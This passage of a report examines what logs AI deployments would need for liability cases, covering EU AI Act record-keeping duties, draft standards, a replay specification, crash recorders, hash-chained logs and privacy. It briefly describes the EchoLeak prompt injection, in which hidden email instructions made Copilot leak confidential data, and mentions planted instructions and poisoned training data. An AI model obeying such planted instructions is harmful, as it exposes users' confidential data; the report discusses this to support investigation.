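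In Europe, Article 73 requires a provider to report once a causal link is reasonably likely. Under the new product liability directive, a court must presume causation if the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof and shows that the link is likely. A claimant may therefore argue that by reporting, the provider conceded that the link is likely. The provider can answer that the deadline forced it to report before it had finished investigating, and that treating a report as a concession would discourage others from reporting. That answer is good for an incomplete first report but much weaker if the completed investigation reached the same conclusion, so the claimant should ask the court to order disclosure of the investigation as well as the report.

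## What AI deployments would need to record

A provider can investigate an incident, or answer a court's disclosure order, only with records made at the time. European law will soon require high-risk AI systems to keep logs, but legislators designed that duty mainly for monitoring whole systems. An expert explaining a particular harm needs a much more detailed record.

### What the AI Act requires

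Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after sale, and let the deployer check how the system is operating.

The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for a lender's credit-scoring system. A log of every score and error message might show that refusals had doubled, but it would not explain why any one applicant was refused. Mahale argues that a provider could log enough to comply with the article and still be unable to say which retrieved document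 or software call determined the result in a contested case.

The law also requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for much longer than its logs. Article 18, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19 requires the provider to keep logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. The documentation explains how the system's parts fit together in general, but not how they interacted on the day of the accident.

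Six months is the minimum, and the period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If one company's agent calls a second company's model and a third company's search tool, each company may keep only its own logs, and no one may have a complete record.

Article 21 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to give regulators the logs it controls when they make a reasoned request. The article gives no such right to an injured person, who has to ask a court for them.

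None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers or screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The stated reason was that standards and national authorities were not ready.

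Many older systems will stay exempt after those dates. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives providers that want to avoid logging a reason to launch early, and later lawsuits may depend on whether an update was a significant change.

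The delivery robot will probably come under separate rules. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the main regime, so the Commission has to write equivalent requirements, including ones on logs, into the machinery regulation. These should apply by 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office the power to make a company under its direct supervision keep any data the Office needs to check compliance. According to White & Case, that supervision now covers certain systems that model developers build on their own models, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. But the Office may use the data it collects only to enforce the AI Act, so a claimant cannot count on seeing it.

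### The unfinished standards

The AI Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU has listed such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Mahale looked for the missing log contents in the Commission's June 2025 request to the standards bodies and found a 32-word specification, which requires the standard to cover everything in Article 12. The request therefore refers the standards bodies back to the Act without supplying the details that the Act leaves to them.

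The European standard written for Article 12 is prEN 18229-1. The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, according to *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a catalogue page of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). The contents list in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) follows the article closely, with headings for events that may indicate risks, substantial modifications and matters for later monitoring. It also has sections on storage and protecting logs, but no heading on replay or on finding the cause of an individual output.

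The German edition of the standard, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists a table of "traceability levels" in its contents, which may be the most promising part. If the higher levels require a record of every step in a decision, and high-risk systems must reach them, the standard would supply much of what the Act leaves out.

The European draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) describes that standard as setting common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and that neither text was finished. CEN's catalogue listed the European version for publication in June 2027. If both standards arrive on time, providers will have about six months to implement them before the December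 2027 deadline.

### A claim that outlives its evidence

Suppose that in January 2028 a provider launches software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, a use the AI Act classes as high-risk. An ambulance service starts using it immediately.

- March 2028: the software ranks a man's stroke as non-urgent. The ambulance comes two hours late, and he is left permanently disabled.
- September 2028: the six months are over, and the provider and the ambulance service delete their logs of the call.
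- June 2029: an audit finds that the software underrates callers with slurred speech, and the man reads about it.

Under the EU's product liability directive, he has three years to sue from when he knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. That gives him until June 2032, almost four years after the logs disappeared. The final limit is ten years after the product went on the market, in this case January 2038. For injuries that take a long time to appear, it is 25 years.

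He can probably prove that the ambulance was late, and he can use the audit to show that the software had a defect. But he may be unable to prove how the software ranked his own call, or whether a human dispatcher changed the ranking. If a recording of the call survives and the provider kept the old version of the software, an expert could run the recording through it. The ten-year documentation only describes how the software was supposed to rank calls.

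The man could have stopped the deletion with a preservation letter, and he knew in March that he had been harmed. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. He would have learned from this notice that software was involved, but not that anything was wrong with it. He also cannot easily use the presumption against defendants who withhold evidence, because defendants have to disclose only what they still have.

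His best argument about the logs is that six months was not an appropriate period to keep them, because an ambulance service's mistakes can take years to come to light. The provider would answer that the Act ties the period to the system's purpose, which is dispatching ambulances, and not to the time limits for lawsuits. Nobody knows yet which reading courts will prefer.

### A recording specification

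Mahale's list, published in September 2026, sets out twelve things an expert would need to rerun an agent's decision and measure the effect of one step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation and lists what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. The table combines the two lists.

| What to record | Causal question it helps to answer | Cost |
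|---|---|---|
| An identifier for the run, the order of its steps, and which earlier output each step used | Which steps led to this decision? | Low |
| The type of each step, and whether its tool is safe to run again | Which steps can an expert rerun? | Low |
| Every step's inputs and outputs, including standing instructions, retrieved documents and the results of safety filters | What did the system receive and do? | Grows with use; much of it may be private |
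| The exact rule that turned the output into a decision | Did the output decide the outcome? | Low |
| The key that generated each random number | Would changing this step alone have changed the outcome? | Almost nothing if built in from the start |
| The probabilities from which a model picked each word | Did the change alter the result, or did chance? | The highest on the list |
| Model version, settings, software and hardware, with a history of changes | Is the expert testing the right system, and did an update cause the fault? | Low, but higher if the provider also keeps working copies |
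| The state of outside data and tools at the time | Did the error come from the system or from the information it was given? | Grows with use |
| The agent's permissions, and who granted them | Who made it possible for the agent to do this? | Low |
| The model's written reasoning | Which possible causes should a replay test? | Moderate, and sensitive |
| All of the above, for as long as the technical documentation | Will the evidence exist when someone sues? | Storage and privacy risks |
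| A shared identifier across companies, and a named holder for each part | Whose component failed? | Low for engineers, but the companies have to agree |
| In any later analysis, whether each effect was positive or negative, and how often a measure was undefined | Do the expert's figures hide effects that cancel out? | Low, and falls on the expert |

The rows on permissions and written reasoning come from Ezell and colleagues, who also supply much of the detail on inputs, tools and change histories. The other rows come from Mahale, with the requirements on step types and tool safety merged into one.

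These records would let an investigator distinguish between the possible causes in the financial advice assistant case. The inputs would show whether the assistant had received a corrupted document or planted instructions, the change history would show whether the model had just been updated, and the filter results would show whether the transaction check had run. If the change history also covered training data, the investigator could use it to find any poisoned examples.

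### What nobody can add later

According to Mahale, the random-number key takes no extra work to include at the design stage but is impossible to add afterwards. A typical program draws its random numbers in order from a single sequence. If the agent makes one extra search in a rerun, every later step receives a different number than it did originally, and the expert can no longer tell the effect of the change from the effect of the new numbers. Calculating each number from the run's identifier, the step's position and the rerun's number prevents this, because an earlier change can no longer affect later numbers.

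Inputs and outside data are also hard to recover. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, and a shopping site will not have a record of what was in the agent's basket. Written reasoning is lost if nobody saved it, and running the agent again may produce different reasoning.

A company on a small budget should begin by recording the random-number key, the inputs and the outside data, because engineers can reconstruct other items later. They can work out the type of a step or the danger of rerunning a tool from the program's code, if they kept it. They can also recalculate a model's word probabilities if they have the exact model, the full input and the original software and hardware.

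Recalculating the probabilities also avoids the largest storage requirement. If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens and the provider stores each probability in two bytes, the probabilities for a 1,000-token answer take up about 200 megabytes, while its text takes up about 4 kilobytes. Mahale expects companies to negotiate the removal of any requirement to store probabilities, and says that dropping it would widen the margins of error without making the analysis impossible. But in Mahale's simulations with 100,000 tokens, reusing the random number without the probabilities reproduced the original token as little as 0.4% of the time, compared with 82% for the method that uses them. The simulations used artificial probabilities, and nobody has repeated them on a real language model.

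### What the specification leaves open

Nobody has tested the specification in a real deployment, and no provider has tried to meet it. Its cost estimates come from reasoning rather than measurement. Mahale claims that such a record would make it possible to attribute an outcome to a step, but does not claim that the attribution would be accurate.

The list also works better for automatic decisions than for human ones, because it requires a fixed, recorded rule that turns the output into the outcome, such as a lender's rule to refuse anyone below 50 points. A radiologist who reads a scan with the help of software follows no such rule. Even a perfect record of the software would leave link 3 unproved unless the system also logged her provisional finding and when she opened the software's result.

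Ezell and colleagues illustrate the value of their list with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public information does not show whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for a user's request, or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning. In a lawsuit over a defective design, the answer could determine which alternative design the claimant proposes, such as a better filter or different training.

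### What car recorders capture and miss

Cars have carried crash recorders for decades. In the United States, a federal rule known as Part 563 sets the minimum data these recorders must store. It does not require manufacturers to install them, but nearly all new cars have one. The recorder constantly overwrites its data and saves the last few seconds when it detects a crash. It must store the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the brake was on, twice a second for the five seconds before impact, along with information about seat belts and airbags. In December 2024 the regulator, NHTSA, extended this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second, and set September 2027 as the compliance date for most new cars.

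In *Benavides*, five seconds of data at 62 mph would have covered about the last 450 feet. A recorder that stored only the federally required data would have shown that the driver was pressing the accelerator, but not whether Autopilot was on or what the cameras had detected. That evidence had to come from the snapshot that Tesla could not find.

The trigger can also miss a fatal crash. The rule requires a recording when the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds, or when an airbag goes off. If a car weighing 1,800 kg hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 mph, the car's speed falls by only about 1.2 mph, so the recorder may save nothing even if the pedestrian dies.

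UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, fills one of these gaps for cars that can keep themselves in their lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires a separate recorder that logs when the automated system switched on or off and why, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. The record must also identify the software version, survive a crash and resist tampering. This is very good evidence for link 1, because it shows whether a human or the software was in control. A similar recorder would show whether supermarket staff were steering the delivery robot. But the regulation does not require the recorder to store what the system detected, so link 2 is still as hard to prove.

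The same design would need little storage on robots. A camera that produces 5 megabits of video a second fills about 22 gigabytes in a ten-hour day, but the 30 seconds around a collision take up only about 19 megabytes. However, the robot should save the exact images its model received, because compressed video differs slightly from them and that can change the model's output.

This design is much harder to apply to systems that cause harm without a collision. When software misses a tumour or refuses a loan, there is no jolt for a sensor to detect. A provider could use other triggers, such as a complaint or an employee overriding the system, but many harms lead to neither until long after the data would have been overwritten. These systems therefore need to record every decision. Fortunately, the inputs to a loan decision take up far less space than a day of video.

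### Proving that a log is unaltered

An opponent may suspect that the company edited its log after the accident. A log is tamper-evident if others can detect such edits. Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require tamper-evident logs, although the draft European standard has a section on protecting logs.

The usual way to make changes to a log detectable is a chain of hashes. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before it, so if anyone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. A company that controls the whole log could still rewrite it and recalculate every hash. But if it deposits the latest hash with an outsider, such as a time-stamping service, once an hour, it cannot rewrite anything older than an hour without creating a mismatch with a deposited hash.

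Engineers can also arrange the hashes as a tree, in which each hash combines the two below it and the top hash covers the entire log. In a log of a million entries, the company can then prove that an entry is in the log by disclosing that entry and about 20 hashes, without revealing any other entry. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to check websites' security certificates.

These methods show that nobody has altered the entries, but not that the entries are true or complete. If the robot never logged commands from its remote operator, or if someone switched off logging before the collision, every hash would still match. Cruise's reports that omitted the dragging of the pedestrian would also have passed such a test.

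A company can make some gaps in a log visible by numbering the entries and adding a routine one every second. If the log then jumps from 6.14 to 6.20 pm, the company has to explain the missing six minutes. These measures don't reveal whether a whole type of information is missing. To find that out, the claimant has to learn what the system was set up to record and compare the log with records the company does not control, such as a bank's list of payments or a bystander's video.

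### Privacy

A broad duty to keep AI logs can affect people who have nothing to do with a case. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright lawsuit in a federal court in New York, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. This included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The news organisations wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices.

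OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep most of those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names helps protect users, but they often tell a chatbot enough about their lives for an acquaintance to recognise them.

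This objection is strong against keeping every chatbot conversation for ten years, but much weaker against keeping 30 seconds of a robot's sensor data after a collision. EU data protection law generally bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and Mahale does not settle how a ten-year period would fit with that rule.

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a limited initial period, extend that period when an incident needs investigation, and keep logs longer from the start where serious harm is more likely, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. These agreements protect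 confidential material well, but customers who have them should keep their own logs, because otherwise there may be no record to investigate.

Hashes could reduce the conflict further. A provider could give the user a signed copy of each conversation and keep only its hash. A user who later sued could prove that the transcript was genuine, and the provider would hold no readable copies. The provider would add a random value to each conversation before hashing it, and include that value in the user's copy, so that outsiders couldn't guess short messages and check the guesses against the hash. This scheme would not help third parties, such as the family of a woman killed by a user who had deleted his copy.

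### Storage costs and trade secrets

The cost of storage is a weak reason not to keep text logs. A million conversations of 10,000 tokens each take up about 40 gigabytes, which costs roughly a dollar a month to store at ordinary cloud prices of about two cents per gigabyte. Even a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) fits into about a terabyte if each takes one byte, so a provider could store a retired version for about $20 a month. Keeping old software and hardware working so that somebody can run the model again costs more. Companies also have to secure the logs, search them and respond to requests for them, which a small firm may find harder to afford than the storage.

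Trade secrets are a better reason to limit who can see records than to avoid keeping them. Courts in the EU can already restrict access to confidential evidence, and the tree of hashes lets a company disclose one entry without the rest. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could examine the model at the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. An expert could then rerun the claimant's conversation without taking a copy of the model.

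Some providers hide a model's full reasoning from their customers, partly to stop competitors from training their own models on it. A deployer therefore cannot log this reasoning, and only the provider can preserve it. The contract between them should require the provider to keep the reasoning and release it after an incident.

### The incentive to record less

A company may worry that a detailed log will mainly help the people who sue it, but a log can reduce what the company pays as well as increase it, depending on the standard of proof. Suppose again that a defect caused 60 of 100 similar injuries, and that a good log would show which 60. Without the log, the company pays nobody in a court that requires near-certainty, and all 100 people in a court that accepts a 60% likelihood. With the log, it pays the 60 people in either court.

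The EU's new liability rules push companies towards the second situation, but the gap in Article 12 weakens this effect. Where the law does not specify what a log must contain, a company can argue that a very sparse log complies, and so avoid the presumption of a defect that applies when logs are missing. A list of minimum contents would help injured people as well as regulators, and would protect careful companies from being undercut by competitors that save money and avoid liability by recording little.

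Records also help defendants. A deployer with a good log can show that the fault lay in its supplier's model and recover what it paid the victim. Engineers also need logs to repair faults, and Mahale thinks most monitoring tools already record enough to reconstruct the steps of a decision, though not enough to rerun one with a single change. Many companies already make these records, so their practical choice is how long to keep them.

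American law requires airliners to carry recorders, but a party to a lawsuit can obtain unpublished cockpit voice recordings only under strict conditions, and nobody may use the accident investigators' official report as evidence in a claim for damages. Airlines and pilots therefore have less to fear from a candid record. Claimants, however, have to prove the cause again with their own experts. A similar rule for AI might reasonably protect a company's internal analysis of an incident, but if it also covered the logs, most claimants would lose the only detailed evidence of what the system did.
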